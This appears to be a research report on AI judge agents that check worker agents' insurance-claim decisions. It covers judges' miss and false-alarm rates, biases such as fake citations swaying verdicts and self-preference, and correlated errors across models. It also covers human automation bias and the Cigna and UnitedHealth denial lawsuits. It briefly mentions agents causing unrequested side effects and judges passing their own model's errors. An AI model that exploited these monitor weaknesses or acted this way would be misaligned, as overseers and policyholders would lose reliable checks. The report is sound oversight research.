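Roy and Singh describe their results as upper bounds. Real submissions are messier than curated cases, and the experiment covered one insurer's guidelines for small and medium-sized businesses. They expect the design to work with GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro but did not test either model.

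Claims would suit a second experiment because worker agents make more mistakes there than in underwriting. Without a judge, the six models in *InsClaimBench* got both the payout decision and the amount right in only 48% to 73% of claims. A researcher could run the same claims with a critic, with a second attempt that costs the same, and with a critic from another developer, then count how many wrong decisions each one corrected and how many right decisions it made wrong.

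## How often do judge models miss errors?

In tests outside insurance, judge models' miss rates (the share of real errors they pass) have ranged from 0% to 100%. Stronger models usually miss fewer errors, but the miss rate also depends on what the judge reads, what it is told to look for, and which model made the errors.

### Judging single answers

The best current judges are good at telling a right answer from a wrong one. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (Subramanian, 2026) tested 18 judges on 350 pairs of answers to hard questions about knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and programming from *JudgeBench* (2024). One answer in each pair is correct, and the judge has to pick it. Claude Opus 5.5 picked correctly 94.7% of the time and GPT-5.6 93.1%. Guessing would score 50%, and GPT-4o often did only slightly better in 2024, according to the survey *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025).

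Both of the leading judges reasoned before giving a verdict. Without reasoning, GPT-5.6 fell to 84.4%. The much smaller Qwen3.5-4B scored 84.0% with reasoning and 65.6% without it. Reasoning raised GPT-5.6's cost from $3.29 to $6.76 per 1,000 verdicts, which is still far less than the $40 cost of one human review.

Opus 5.5 scored 94.7% on pairs of answers in which one was always wrong. It only had to decide which one, and it could compare the two to find the error. A judge agent usually gets a single draft, which is probably right, so the score doesn't measure what share of a worker agent's errors Opus 5.5 would catch.

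*Refusing the Impossible* (2026) tested a judge on hallucinations in computer code, such as calls to functions that don't exist, which are a fairly clear-cut kind of error. On 138 answers labelled by humans, the judge caught 93% of the hallucinations with a precision of 89%. The researchers rechecked every answer on which they and the judge disagreed before settling the labels, which may have raised the judge's scores a little.

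Long inputs are harder to judge. Subramanian also tested models on 243 pairs of answers about texts of 4,000 to 64,000 tokens. GPT-5.6 with reasoning picked the better answer 82.7% of the time, compared with 71.8% for Opus 5.5 and 73.0% for the small model Claude Haiku 5.5. The exact figures are uncertain because there were at most 59 pairs at each length, but scores on short questions are still a poor basis for choosing a judge for long claim files.

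### Judging whole agent runs

A judge agent in insurance often has to review a chain of steps, such as reading an invoice, searching for earlier claims and calculating a payment. The most similar tests use agents that operate websites. *AgentRewardBench* (Lù and Kazemnejad, 2025) reports expert reviews of 1,302 such runs for success, side effects and needless repetition. Subramanian tested judges on 292 of these runs, of which 200 had failed. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (Rosset, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) adds another 246 runs with human verdicts and compares existing judges with a new one, the Universal Verifier.

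In these papers, a "false positive" is a failed run that the judge passes. For an insurer that is a miss, so the table uses catch rates and false alarm rates instead. The rates for the first four judges are calculated from the precision and recall that Subramanian reports.

| Runs | Judge | Failed runs it caught | Good runs it rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 292 (Subramanian) | Claude Opus 5.5 | 97% | 46% |
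| | GPT-5.6 with reasoning | 93% | 35% |
| | Claude Haiku 5.5 | 98% | 65% |
| | Kev-4B | 79% | 12% |
| 140 (Rosset and colleagues) | WebVoyager's judge with GPT-4o | 55% | 24% |
| | WebVoyager's judge with GPT-5.2 | 90% | 44% |
| | Universal Verifier with GPT-5.2 | 99% | 32% |
| 106 (Rosset and colleagues) | WebVoyager's judge with GPT-4o | 40% | 12% |
| | WebVoyager's judge with GPT-5.2 | 72% | 18% |
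| | Universal Verifier with GPT-5.2 | 92% | 31% |

A judge can have a high catch rate simply because it rejects most runs. Haiku 5.5 caught 98% of the failures but also rejected most of the good runs. Kev-4B, a small "decision model" that returns probabilities instead of text, passed far more failures and far more good runs.

Most of these runs had failed, but most insurance drafts are right. If 5% of an insurer's drafts were wrong, a judge with Opus 5.5's rates would flag 48% of all drafts, and nine in ten of those flags would be false. The insurer could choose a more lenient threshold, and Opus 5.5 would probably still do well there, because it was the best of Subramanian's judges at ranking successful runs above failed ones.

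All of the judges struggled with side effects, where an agent does something nobody asked for. The general-purpose models reached only 27% to 34% on a score that combines catch rate and precision, though just 19 runs had side effects. In insurance, this could be an agent that pays the right sum for the burst pipe but also overwrites the homeowner's address.

Switching WebVoyager's judge to GPT-5.2 cut its misses but almost doubled its false alarms on the larger of the two sets. The Universal Verifier used the same model and did better on both counts, so its design must account for the difference. It writes a checklist from the task alone, so the agent's behaviour can't influence the criteria. It then finds the most relevant screenshots for each item and scores the checklist with and without them, which exposes claims that the screenshots don't support. It also checks for side effects in another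 pass. Rosset and colleagues attribute about half of their improvement in agreement with people to the checklists.

The human labels weren't perfect either. After reading the Universal Verifier's reasons, annotators changed 16.6% of their verdicts on whether a run had succeeded, nearly always from success to failure. Either the verifier had found failures that the annotators missed, or its reasons led them to mark successful runs as failures.

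*VeriCUA* (2026) describes a judge that can decline to decide. On tasks in Android apps, it passed 7.7% of failed runs, compared with 15.4% for an ordinary judge that looks at screenshots. It decided 82% of the runs and was right on 95.1% of those. An insurer could send the cases that such a judge leaves undecided to people.

### Faults the judge can't see or can't report

A judge may also seem to catch errors that don't appear in the text it is given. Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, planted faults in correct runs of a simulated support desk, with 400 runs in all. Four types of fault left the final reply to the customer unchanged. A judge with 14 billion parameters, shown only the request and the reply, flagged 34% to 76% of these faulty runs, depending on the type. But it flagged the clean versions of the same runs equally often, because the text it received was identical, so it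 had no ability to detect those faults.

When Mohammadi told the same model to check each step, it flagged all of those faults and none of 100 clean runs. In an insurance pipeline, a worker that skipped the search for earlier claims might write the same payment letter as one that ran it, and then only a judge that checks the steps could detect the omission.

The worst result comes from a system in commercial use. In *Catching One in Five*, Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026) studied an agent that takes orders for a coffee brand in Singapore, along with its built-in judge. Human reviewers confirmed 23 distinct defects in 100 computer-generated conversations with the agent. The automatic gate meant to stop bad conversations stopped none of them. In an overlapping batch, people identified nine recurring problems, and the gate caught two.

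The judge recorded many more possible bugs than the gate acted on. In another set of 220 conversations, it wrote 125 notes about possible bugs, 114 of which concerned the shopping cart or order confirmation. But the judge could score only intent, brand voice and personalisation, so it filed 113 of the 114 under brand voice. Even correct labels would have made no difference, because the gate responded only to crashes and a few fixed tests and did not use the scores.

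Problems that developed over several messages were the hardest to catch. In one conversation, a customer mentions a dairy allergy after filling the cart, then tells the agent to confirm the order anyway. The last message alone doesn't show the danger. An insurance judge might similarly note an earlier slow leak under the sink, but the payment still goes out if the judge's verdict form has fields only for the amount and the deductible.

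### When checking fails in multi-agent systems

Cemri and colleagues (2025) studied failed runs to find out what had gone wrong. Their taxonomy, as summarised in *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026), draws on 1,642 recorded runs of seven multi-agent frameworks and sorts 14 types of failure into three groups: poor system design, agents that work at cross purposes, and failures to check the result. *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) quotes their conclusion that better models alone will not be enough, because a badly organised group can fail even when its members are capable.

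*Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applied the taxonomy to newer models. Checking failures made up 23.5% of the failures it found. Some agents didn't check their output properly, and others checked it but approved something wrong. Agents using Gemini 3 Flash gave a wrong approval in 66% of failed runs and 14% of successful ones, compared with 83% and 43% for Kimi-K2.

Part of that gap follows from the definition, since an agent that approves its final answer and then fails must have approved something wrong. The figures don't show that a better check would have prevented 66% of the failures, because the worker might have been unable to fix the problem.

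A bad result often gets past a check, and there may be no other warning. *MAESTRO* (2026) found that about 75% of failures in multi-agent systems were silent, meaning the software ran without an error message and returned an answer that looked plausible but was unusable.

### Why can agreement be high when the catch rate is low?

Developers often test a judge by measuring how often it agrees with people. If the people are right, agreement is the same as accuracy. With *e* again as the error rate, *c* as the catch rate and *f* as the false alarm rate,

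agreement = 1 − *e*(1 − *c*) − (1 − *e*)*f*.

When errors are rare, the catch rate hardly affects how often a judge agrees with people, so a judge that misses most errors can score higher than one that catches most of them. Suppose 5% of drafts are wrong. A judge that catches 20% of the errors and flags 0.5% of the correct drafts agrees with people 95.5% of the time. One that catches 90% of the errors but flags 6% of the correct drafts agrees with them 93.8% of the time.

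*LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models* (2026) tested whether current models could find faulty items in BLiMP, a set of sentence pairs in which one sentence should be grammatical and the other not. The models missed most of the faulty pairs, even though they agreed with the human majority on 93.7% to 95.3% of pairs when choosing between the two sentences. A panel of five people agreed on 93.4%.

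The paper's other figures imply that only about 4% of the pairs were faulty. A program that approved every pair would therefore have agreed with the majority about 96% of the time, more than any of the models did. The models flagged more when they rated each sentence separately. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then caught 52% of the faulty pairs, but only 13% of its flags were correct. Its agreement fell to 82.7%, so anyone choosing by agreement alone would have kept the version that flagged less.

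Correlation with human scores is similarly weak evidence that a judge will catch errors. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) compared 54 judges with human raters and found the highest correlation for Llama 3 70B, an open model from 2024, just ahead of GPT-4.5. Llama may well score ordinary answers much as people do, but that doesn't tell us much about whether it would notice a wrong date on page 40 of a claim file.

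### Which biases do current judges still have?

Zheng and colleagues reported in 2023 that judge models could favour an answer because of its position, because it was long, or because they had written it themselves. Subramanian measured how often similar features still change the verdicts of current models. In each test, the judge compared two answers, one of which was better. All the judges had instructions not to reward length or a confident tone.

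| What changes | GPT-5.6 with reasoning | Claude Opus 5.5 | Claude Haiku 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The answers swap places | 1.4% | 2.6% | 29.3% |
| The worse answer becomes longer | 3% | 3% | 6% |
| The wrong answer claims that it was double-checked | 0.4% | 1.1% | 5.0% |
| The worse answer cites a fake web page | 30% | 27% | 28% |
| The better answer sounds angry | 86% | 91% | 69% |
| The better answer sounds sad | 69% | 58% | 79% |

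The figures are the share of verdicts that changed, except in the third row, which counts only verdicts that were correct before the change.

Position bias has almost disappeared in the two judges that reason, but not in Haiku 5.5. It matters only when a judge chooses between several drafts, because it can't arise when there is just one.

Length still has some effect on judges' accuracy. On a separate benchmark, GPT-5.6 without reasoning found the correct answer 92% of the time when that answer was more elaborate, and 84% of the time when the wrong answer was more elaborate. Haiku 5.5 scored 86% and 71%. The gap nearly vanished for two decision models when Subramanian gave them a reference answer and asked only whether the final answer matched it.

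A confident claim of accuracy now has little effect on verdicts, but a fake citation changed more than a quarter of each model's verdicts in the table. This should worry insurers, because a draft that cites "policy, page 12" looks more carefully prepared even if page 12 is about something else. Insurers therefore have good reason to have program code open the cited page before the judge reads the draft. Text in the submitted documents can also mislead a judge.

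The problem may be smaller in insurance than the results for anger and sadness suggest. These judges were choosing the better reply to a user, and an angry reply is arguably worse even if its facts are the same. A judge that only compares statements with a file might be less affected by emotional tone.

Judge models favour their own writing. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) had models rank answers to medical questions, including their own. Every judge ranked its own answer higher than outside judges did, and favoured other answers from its model family by about as much. Revealing who wrote each answer made the bias slightly smaller, so hiding the names doesn't remove it.

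*Who Judges Matters* (2026) points out that simple comparisons can confuse bias with quality, since a judge from a strong model family may rank related models highly because their answers are better. For an insurer, it matters more whether the judge also favors related models' wrong answers.

### Does a judge miss its own worker's errors?

In *Verification Mirage* (2026), models judged wrong answers to questions about medical images without being told which model had written them. Every model was more likely to accept its own wrong answers than those of other models, after adjusting for how lenient each judge was in general and how convincing each model's errors were.

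This affects the most important number in the system, the share of all cases where the worker is wrong and the judge misses it. That share is

P(worker is wrong) × P(judge passes the draft, given that this worker is wrong).

If the worker agent gets 5% of cases wrong and the judge misses 20% of those errors, 1% of all cases, or 100 in 10,000, will have an undetected error. This calculation holds only if the 20% applies to this worker's errors, and a vendor may have measured it on other models' errors. If all of the worker's errors come from blind spots that the judge shares, and the judge misses 60% of them, 3% of cases will have an undetected error.

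The truth will usually be somewhere between the two. If a share *s* of the worker's errors falls in shared blind spots, the miss rate is

0.6*s* + 0.2(1 − *s*).

With *s* at one quarter, the miss rate is 30%, and 1.5% of cases have an error that the judge misses. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) notes that a judge's error rates can depend on the runs it reads, so rates measured on one agent may not hold for another.

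A judge's miss rate may not carry over to a new version of the same worker. Suppose a worker makes 500 errors in 10,000 claims, of which 400 are easy to spot and 100 are hard. The judge misses 10% of the easy errors and 60% of the hard ones, for a total of 100, or 20%. The insurer then upgrades to a worker that makes only 50 easy errors but still makes all 100 hard ones. At the same rates, the judge now misses 65 of 150 errors, or 43%. The upgrade reduced the worker's errors by 70%, but reduced the errors that reached customers by only 35%.

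Evidence from mathematics supports the idea that better workers make errors that are harder to catch. In *Hard2Verify* (2025), GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 checked one another's solutions and their own. All three caught errors more easily in solutions by Sonnet 4, the weakest of them. These models are old, but newer ones may well show the same pattern.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) studied how often different models make the same mistake, using more than 350 models, in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. On one set of 14,042 multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. They would have matched a third of the time if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. On a larger set of models, with more options per question, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% by chance.

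Some of this agreement is probably due to the questions, because one wrong option is often more tempting than the rest and would attract even independent models. But models from the same company or with the same basic architecture agreed more often than others. More accurate models also shared more errors, even when they came from different companies.

Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to mark another's. The judging model gave credit whenever the other model's answer matched its own, so two identical mistakes counted as a correct answer. Judges overrated models that were weaker than themselves, especially models from the same company. They underrated stronger models because they marked correct answers wrong when their own answers were wrong.

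Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, let nine judges mark written answers by 39 models. They measured how similar two models are with

*κ* = (*c*ₒ − *c*ₑ) / (1 − *c*ₑ),

where *c*ₒ is how often the two models agree and *c*ₑ is how often they would agree if they had their actual accuracies but were otherwise independent. A value of 0 means no more agreement than chance, and 1 means complete agreement.

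Goel and colleagues found that all nine judges gave higher marks to models that resembled them, even after accounting for the models' accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from its smaller relative, Qwen2.5-7B, as correct, and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. The true scores on a multiple-choice version of the questions were 41% and 51%, so the judge greatly overrated both models and ranked the weaker one higher. Goel and colleagues also found that models' mistakes became more alike as the models became more capable.

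### Do panels and other model families help?

Choosing a judge from another company may help only a little. In the study by Kim and colleagues, the rate of identical mistakes was only 2 to 7 percentage points higher when models came from the same company, other things being equal, so most of the overlap did not depend on sharing a company.

Panels suffer from the same problem. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. This is close to a fact-checker's choice between "supported", "contradicted" and "not found". The correct label was the majority view of 100 people. If *k* is the number of judges and *φ* the average correlation between their errors, the panel is worth

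*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*φ*)

independent votes. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.39, that comes to 2.2.

The nine-judge panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for its best member. A majority vote of independent judges with the same individual accuracy would have been right about 94% of the time. On two similar datasets, the best single judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points. Even when all nine judges agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time.

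Kohli chose many items on which people disagree and used models from 2025 or earlier, so today's judges would probably be more accurate, though perhaps not more independent. Keeping only the best judge from each family reduced the panel from 2.2 effective votes to 1.9. In each of the three pairs with the most similar errors, the two judges came from different companies.

A panel doesn't have to vote by majority, though. An insurer could escalate a case whenever either of two judges objects, so that an error slips through only if both miss it. If each judge misses a share *m* of errors and their misses have a correlation *φ*, the share that both miss is

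*m*² + *φm*(1 − *m*).

If each judge misses 20% of errors (*m* = 20%), two independent judges would both miss 4%. If Kohli's correlation of 0.39 applied here, they would both miss about 10%. If 5% of cases contain errors, about 0.5% of all cases would then have an undetected error, compared with 1% with one judge. Halving the undetected errors may well be worth the cost of a second judge, but the insurer would also have to deal with both judges' false alarms.

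Adding more judges can't remove errors that all of them miss. *Beyond Consensus* (2025) had 14 models check labels that other models had produced. The 14 unanimously recognised 58% of the valid labels, but only 2% of the invalid ones. They all missed the same 26% of the invalid labels, so those errors would have survived even if one objection had been enough to reject a label. The 14 included models as old as Claude 3 Opus, and newer ones should do better.

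So far, specialised judges seem to make much the same mistakes as general-purpose models. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared the decision model Jev with ordinary language models that graded work against a written standard. The language models repeated nearly all of Jev's confident errors, even when allowed to reason at length, so passing Jev's doubtful cases to them gained little.

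Subramanian had better results combining another decision model, pplx-decider, with Opus 5.5. On a test of instruction-following, pplx-decider sent the 17% of cases where its confidence was lowest to Opus 5.5, and the two together matched Opus 5.5 alone at about a fifth of the cost. The difference may lie in the kind of mistake, since escalation can only correct the cheaper judge's errors in cases where that judge has low confidence.

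Decision models also did much better with a reference answer. Given GPT-5.6's answer to each *JudgeBench* question, 11 of the 14 scored between 90.3% and 93.4%, close to the best reasoning judges. The plumber's invoice is a safer reference, though, because a judge that relies on GPT-5.6's answer repeats its mistakes. If GPT-5.6 is also the worker agent, it may well make the same mistake in its work and in the reference answer, and the judge will take the match as confirmation.

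### When a judge from the same family is the better choice

A strong judge from the worker's own model family can still catch more errors than a weaker judge from another family. In Subramanian's main test, an older OpenAI model wrote the answers. GPT-5.6 with reasoning, also from OpenAI, chose correctly for 93.1% of the pairs, while Anthropic's Haiku 5.5 did so for 70.1%. Opus 5.5 scored 1.6 points higher than GPT-5.6, a difference of only about six pairs out of 350.

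*Hard2Verify* reports a similar case, in which Claude Sonnet 4 couldn't identify errors by GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro because it was a weaker judge, even though it belongs to a different model family. GPT-5 was more reliable at criticising its own work than Gemini 2.5 Pro was. In Tanveer's experiment with mathematics problems, too, the same-model reviewer caught the highest share of errors, though it also raised the most false alarms.

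A judge can find errors in a worker's output even when both are the same model, and *VeriHarness* (2026) explains why. The judge can focus on one statement, whereas the worker had to produce the whole result. It can look up a source or redo a calculation to check a specific point in doubt. If it has several attempts at the same task, it can investigate where they differ. People can also give it a checklist, including requirements that every attempt overlooked.

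For the burst-pipe claim, the judge's access to the invoice may matter more than its manufacturer.

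## Do human reviewers catch the errors that reach them?

Human reviewers catch some of the errors that reach them, but in experiments they catch far fewer when an AI system has already endorsed the wrong answer. Nobody appears to have measured this for a judge agent in insurance. The closest evidence comes from medicine, where reviewers also read a file and reach a decision, and from two disputes over how American health insurers deny claims.

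### How a verdict changes the reviewer's task

With a judge agent, the claims handler on the burst-pipe file decides whether to agree with a verdict instead of working out what happened from scratch. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), an experiment in which people assess property listings with AI advice, notes that a person can get a yes-or-no decision right only by following correct advice or overriding incorrect advice. In the earlier batch of 10,000 claims, a handler could meet four situations.

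| Draft and verdict | Claims | What the handler should do | Likely mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong, flagged | 320 | Accept the objection | Dismiss it as another false alarm |
| Correct, flagged | 480 | Override the objection | "Fix" a correct decision |
| Wrong, passed | 80 | Override the approval | Sign it |
| Correct, passed | 9,120 | Accept the approval | Change a correct decision |

If the insurer sends people only the flagged claims, they never see the 80 errors that the judge passed. At 20 minutes each, the 800 reviews take about 267 hours, and 160 of those hours go to claims with nothing wrong. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) cites research showing that false alarms often lead people to disregard an aid, so a handler who has just dismissed five false objections may well dismiss a correct one.

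If a person signs off every claim, as in Allianz's Nemo project, handlers also see the 9,200 approvals, about one in 115 of which is wrong. A handler who signs 30 a day would meet an error roughly every four working days. Signing without reading would be right 99% of the time, so handlers who do it would have little reason, from their own experience, to stop.

Researchers divide the errors caused by automation bias, or over-reliance on a machine's answer, into two kinds. In an error of commission, someone follows wrong advice, as when a handler pays $4,300 because the summary gives that incorrect figure. In an error of omission, someone misses a problem because the machine didn't point it out, as when a handler never looks for the earlier slow leak under the sink because no agent mentioned it.

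An approving summary can mislead a human reviewer. For example, "Cover confirmed, burst pipe, pay $4,300" gives the handler a conclusion before they have examined the claim, and omits that no document establishes the cause. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes an experiment in which seeing a risk score before making a decision moved people's decisions towards the score without making them more accurate.

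### What happens when the advice is wrong?

The clearest estimate in the review article *Augmentation or erosion?* comes from a study by Dratsch and colleagues, in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale. The radiologists saw a suggested rating for each mammogram and believed it came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

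| Radiologists | Correct ratings, right suggestion | Correct ratings, wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the most experienced group misjudged more than half of the mammograms that came with a wrong suggestion. If claims handlers caught errors at the same rate and never introduced errors into correct drafts, a $40 review of a possible $2,000 error would be worth its cost only if the chance of error were above 4.4%, compared with 2% if they caught every error. At the inexperienced group's rate, the threshold would be about 10%.

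The suggestions in this study were wrong far more often than most insurance drafts would be, so the result could look better or worse than it would in practice. Frequent errors give people more chances to become suspicious, while rare ones are easier to overlook. The study also compares right suggestions with wrong ones, so it doesn't show how the radiologists would have done unaided. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulated diagnosis study with 223 health professionals that did include an unaided comparison. Correct advice helped them a great deal, but wrong advice made them less accurate than they were without advice.

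The effect looks smaller when people form their own view first. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue samples, then saw an AI estimate. In 67 of 560 assessments, they moved their estimate across a 25% threshold to the AI's side. Of those changes, 29 corrected a mistake and 38 replaced a right answer with a wrong one. The paper reports an automation bias rate of about 7% (38 of 560), but the 560 include assessments where the AI was right, so the rate when the AI was wrong must be higher. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), West Point cadets and members of the public also gave their own answer first, and the rates were between 3.9% and 9.0%.

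The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked suggested annotations. They corrected fewer errors when a correction took extra work, and also when they had a more favourable attitude to AI. Many claims systems probably also make correcting harder than approving, by letting reviewers approve a draft with one click but requiring them to fill in a form before overriding it.

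These results fit a much larger body of older work. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It found that, on average, people working with AI did worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The losses were in decision-making tasks, while content-creation tasks showed more promise. According to MIT Sloan, combinations were also more likely to help where people alone were better than the AI. Comparing a team with the better of the two is a demanding standard, since the team can beat an unaided person and still fail to beat the AI. The AI systems in those experiments are also now old.

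Some studies find little or no automation bias. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found it and four that didn't. Five of the nine recruited online workers for tasks in which they had no stake or expertise, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. When experts did tasks from their own jobs, the evidence for bias was much weaker or absent.

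A randomised trial in real clinics also suggests this. In *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, some doctors received a chatbot's assessment of the patient before the consultation. A classifier could barely distinguish their notes from those of doctors without the chatbot, so they probably weren't copying its conclusions. But this comparison doesn't show what the doctors did when an assessment was wrong, and they could also question the patient themselves.

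Claims handlers may show less bias than online workers because they are experts doing a familiar job, but the radiologists were also experts, and rating mammograms is ordinary work for them. Handlers also rarely see the damage in person. They often have only the file that the agents have already read, and other claims are waiting.

### Cigna and the 1.2-second review

Two disputes in American health insurance are about whether people who signed off on software's output in live cases really made the decisions they were supposed to make. Cigna's PxDx compares claims with a list, and UnitedHealth's nH Predict estimates how long a patient will need care, but neither system was a judge agent.

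Cigna's PxDx ("procedure-to-diagnosis") software uses a list of which illnesses justify which tests to pick out claims that don't match. ProPublica reported in 2023 that Cigna's doctors then signed the refusals in batches without opening the patients' files. "It takes all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time," one former Cigna doctor said. According to internal documents, the doctors refused more than 300,000 claims in two months of 2022 and spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

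At 1.2 seconds each, 300,000 refusals take 100 hours. At five minutes each, they would have taken 25,000 hours, which is full-time work for about 75 doctors over the two months. Cigna also sent its doctors a monthly scorecard showing how many PxDx cases they had cleared.

Former executives told ProPublica that properly processing a refusal could cost a few hundred dollars, so Cigna had found it cheaper to pay many small claims than to examine them. The cost of a real review had therefore protected patients from refusals of small claims until batch signatures removed that protection. When Cigna considered adding a nerve test to the list in 2014, it expected to refuse 17,800 more claims a year and save $2.4 million, or about $135 per refusal, and it went on to add the test.

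One of the refused claims was for a $350 blood test that confirmed Nick van Terheyden's vitamin D deficiency. He appealed, and a second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because his records showed no earlier deficiency. Seven months after the test, an outside doctor read the records and found that it had been necessary. One Cigna document estimated that only 5% of patients would appeal a refusal.

Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said that PxDx was created to speed up payment for routine screenings, and that it was "incorrect" to say doctors could reject claims without examining them. It also said that the reviews happen after treatment, so they don't stop anyone from receiving care. Cigna argued in court that the lawsuits were based on a misunderstanding of how PxDx works and when the company uses it, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial)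 win in improper claim denial lawsuit*. Cigna (2025) also denies that PxDx is an "algorithm".

In its *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025), the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California let part of one suit against Cigna continue. The court dismissed the claims for wrongly refused benefits because the patients hadn't identified the plan terms that entitled them to payment, according to Thomson Reuters' *Challenge to use of automated algorithm in benefit decisions allowed to proceed*. It also dismissed three plaintiffs because PxDx had not handled their insurance claims, according to Courthouse News. In August 2026 the two sides proposed new deadlines in a *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), under which the plaintiffs would ask to represent a wider class of patients by October 29 and Cigna would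 respond by January 11, 2027. The existing schedule set the trial for November 2027, so a ruling on the reviews themselves is probably a long way off.

If ProPublica's account is right, the doctors who signed the refusals couldn't have caught a mistake like the one in van Terheyden's case, because the evidence was in a file that nobody opened. A more accurate program would make fewer mistakes, but it wouldn't help doctors catch the rest if they still signed refusals without opening the files.

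### UnitedHealth and the predicted length of stay

UnitedHealth's subsidiary naviHealth uses nH Predict for patients who need rehabilitation after a hospital stay. Potter (2026), a critic of the industry, reports in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands* that the tool compares each patient with about six million others and predicts how many days of care they will need. The article describes the case of Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old who broke his leg and ankle in 2022. UnitedHealthcare covered about 19 days of rehabilitation, and his family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died. His estate and other patients sued in November 2023, alleging that the company broke its contracts by using the tool to refuse care.

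The complaint about nH Predict alleges that about 90% of refusals were overturned when patients appealed, and that only about 0.2% appealed. Out of 10,000 refusals, that would be 20 appeals and 18 reversals, with no information about the other 9,980. Patients with strong cases may be more likely to appeal, so the error rate among the rest could be much lower. The 90% figure therefore doesn't measure the tool's accuracy, although news reports often call it an "error rate".

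Potter cites internal documents showing that naviHealth aimed in 2023 to keep patients' stays within 1% of the predicted days, and that employees who missed the target risked discipline. A reviewer facing that risk has a personal reason to agree with the prediction, even with the full file and plenty of time to read it.

UnitedHealth denies the allegations. Its Optum division says the tool isn't used to make coverage determinations, according to Becker's *Judge denies UnitedHealth's bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case*. The judge dismissed several claims but allowed those for breach of contract, because the plan documents told patients that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make the decisions. The case therefore depends largely on who made those decisions.

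In March 2026 the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) required UnitedHealth to hand over documents on how nH Predict works, whether the company designed it to replace physicians' decisions, how the company rewarded staff, and what its AI review board did, but not the source code. The order also cites a Senate report that the company's refusal rate for this kind of care more than doubled after it started using naviHealth and the tool in 2019. The increase doesn't show how many of the extra refusals were wrong.

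The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota had not certified a class when UnitedHealth Group filed its *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026) in September. In its *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026), the court gave the plaintiffs until December 31, 2026, to request certification and expected the case to be ready for trial in December 2027. Those dates may slip, because the court extended one deadline in its *Scheduling Order* (2026) of September 1 and asked both sides to propose changes to others.

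### What makes reviewers more likely to catch an error?

Asking people to decide before they see the AI's recommendation reduces over-reliance, according to research cited in *Trusting the Tool*. As suggested earlier for physicians who review medical refusals, the handler would enter "pay $7,900" before seeing the agents' figure of $4,300. This doesn't fully prevent over-reliance, since the pathology experts also committed to an answer first and sometimes abandoned a correct one. It also takes longer, because the handler has to work through the whole claim instead of checking a draft.

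The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* reports that combining the answers of people and AI models gave better results than either group alone, because the two made different mistakes. The study covered more than 40,000 diagnoses of some 2,100 realistic written cases. A handler who simply copies the judge's answer makes the same mistakes as the judge, so combining their answers gains nothing.

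Explanations can increase over-reliance on an AI's answer, and they reduce it mainly when checking the answer is easier than solving the problem from scratch. This favors showing evidence on the reviewer's screen instead of a verdict. An image of the invoice total beside the worker's figure of $4,800 lets the handler see the error in a second. A paragraph arguing that the leak was probably sudden is much harder to check, and may only make the conclusion more persuasive.

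The screen can also show each finding separately. One version of the interface in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* shows the advice from each type of evidence alongside the combined advice, so that people can see when the sources disagree. An insurer could do the same with the photographs, the invoice and the claim form. A reviewer would then still see "Cause of leak: not found" even when the overall advice was to approve the claim.

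**Planted test cases.** An insurer can put claims with known errors into a handler's queue and count how many the handler catches, as long as it then stops the payments. The mammogram study, which used much the same method, shows that planted errors can measure over-reliance, but not that they reduce it. They would at least make errors less rare. One planted error a day would give the handler with 30 approvals an error to find every day instead of every four days.

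The timing of these cases may matter too. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that people's first experiences with a system strongly shape how they use it later, so a new handler should probably see some wrong verdicts in the first week of training rather than a long run of correct ones.

The evidence for limiting cases per hour is weaker than one might expect. In the pathology experiment, experts made wrong switches about as often with time pressure as without it, but their estimates were further off under pressure. A slower pace might therefore reduce the size of mistakes more than their number. A limit is still necessary to prevent extreme speeds, because nobody can read a medical file in 1.2 seconds. But a limit doesn't ensure that reviewers read the file, which is another reason to record what they open.

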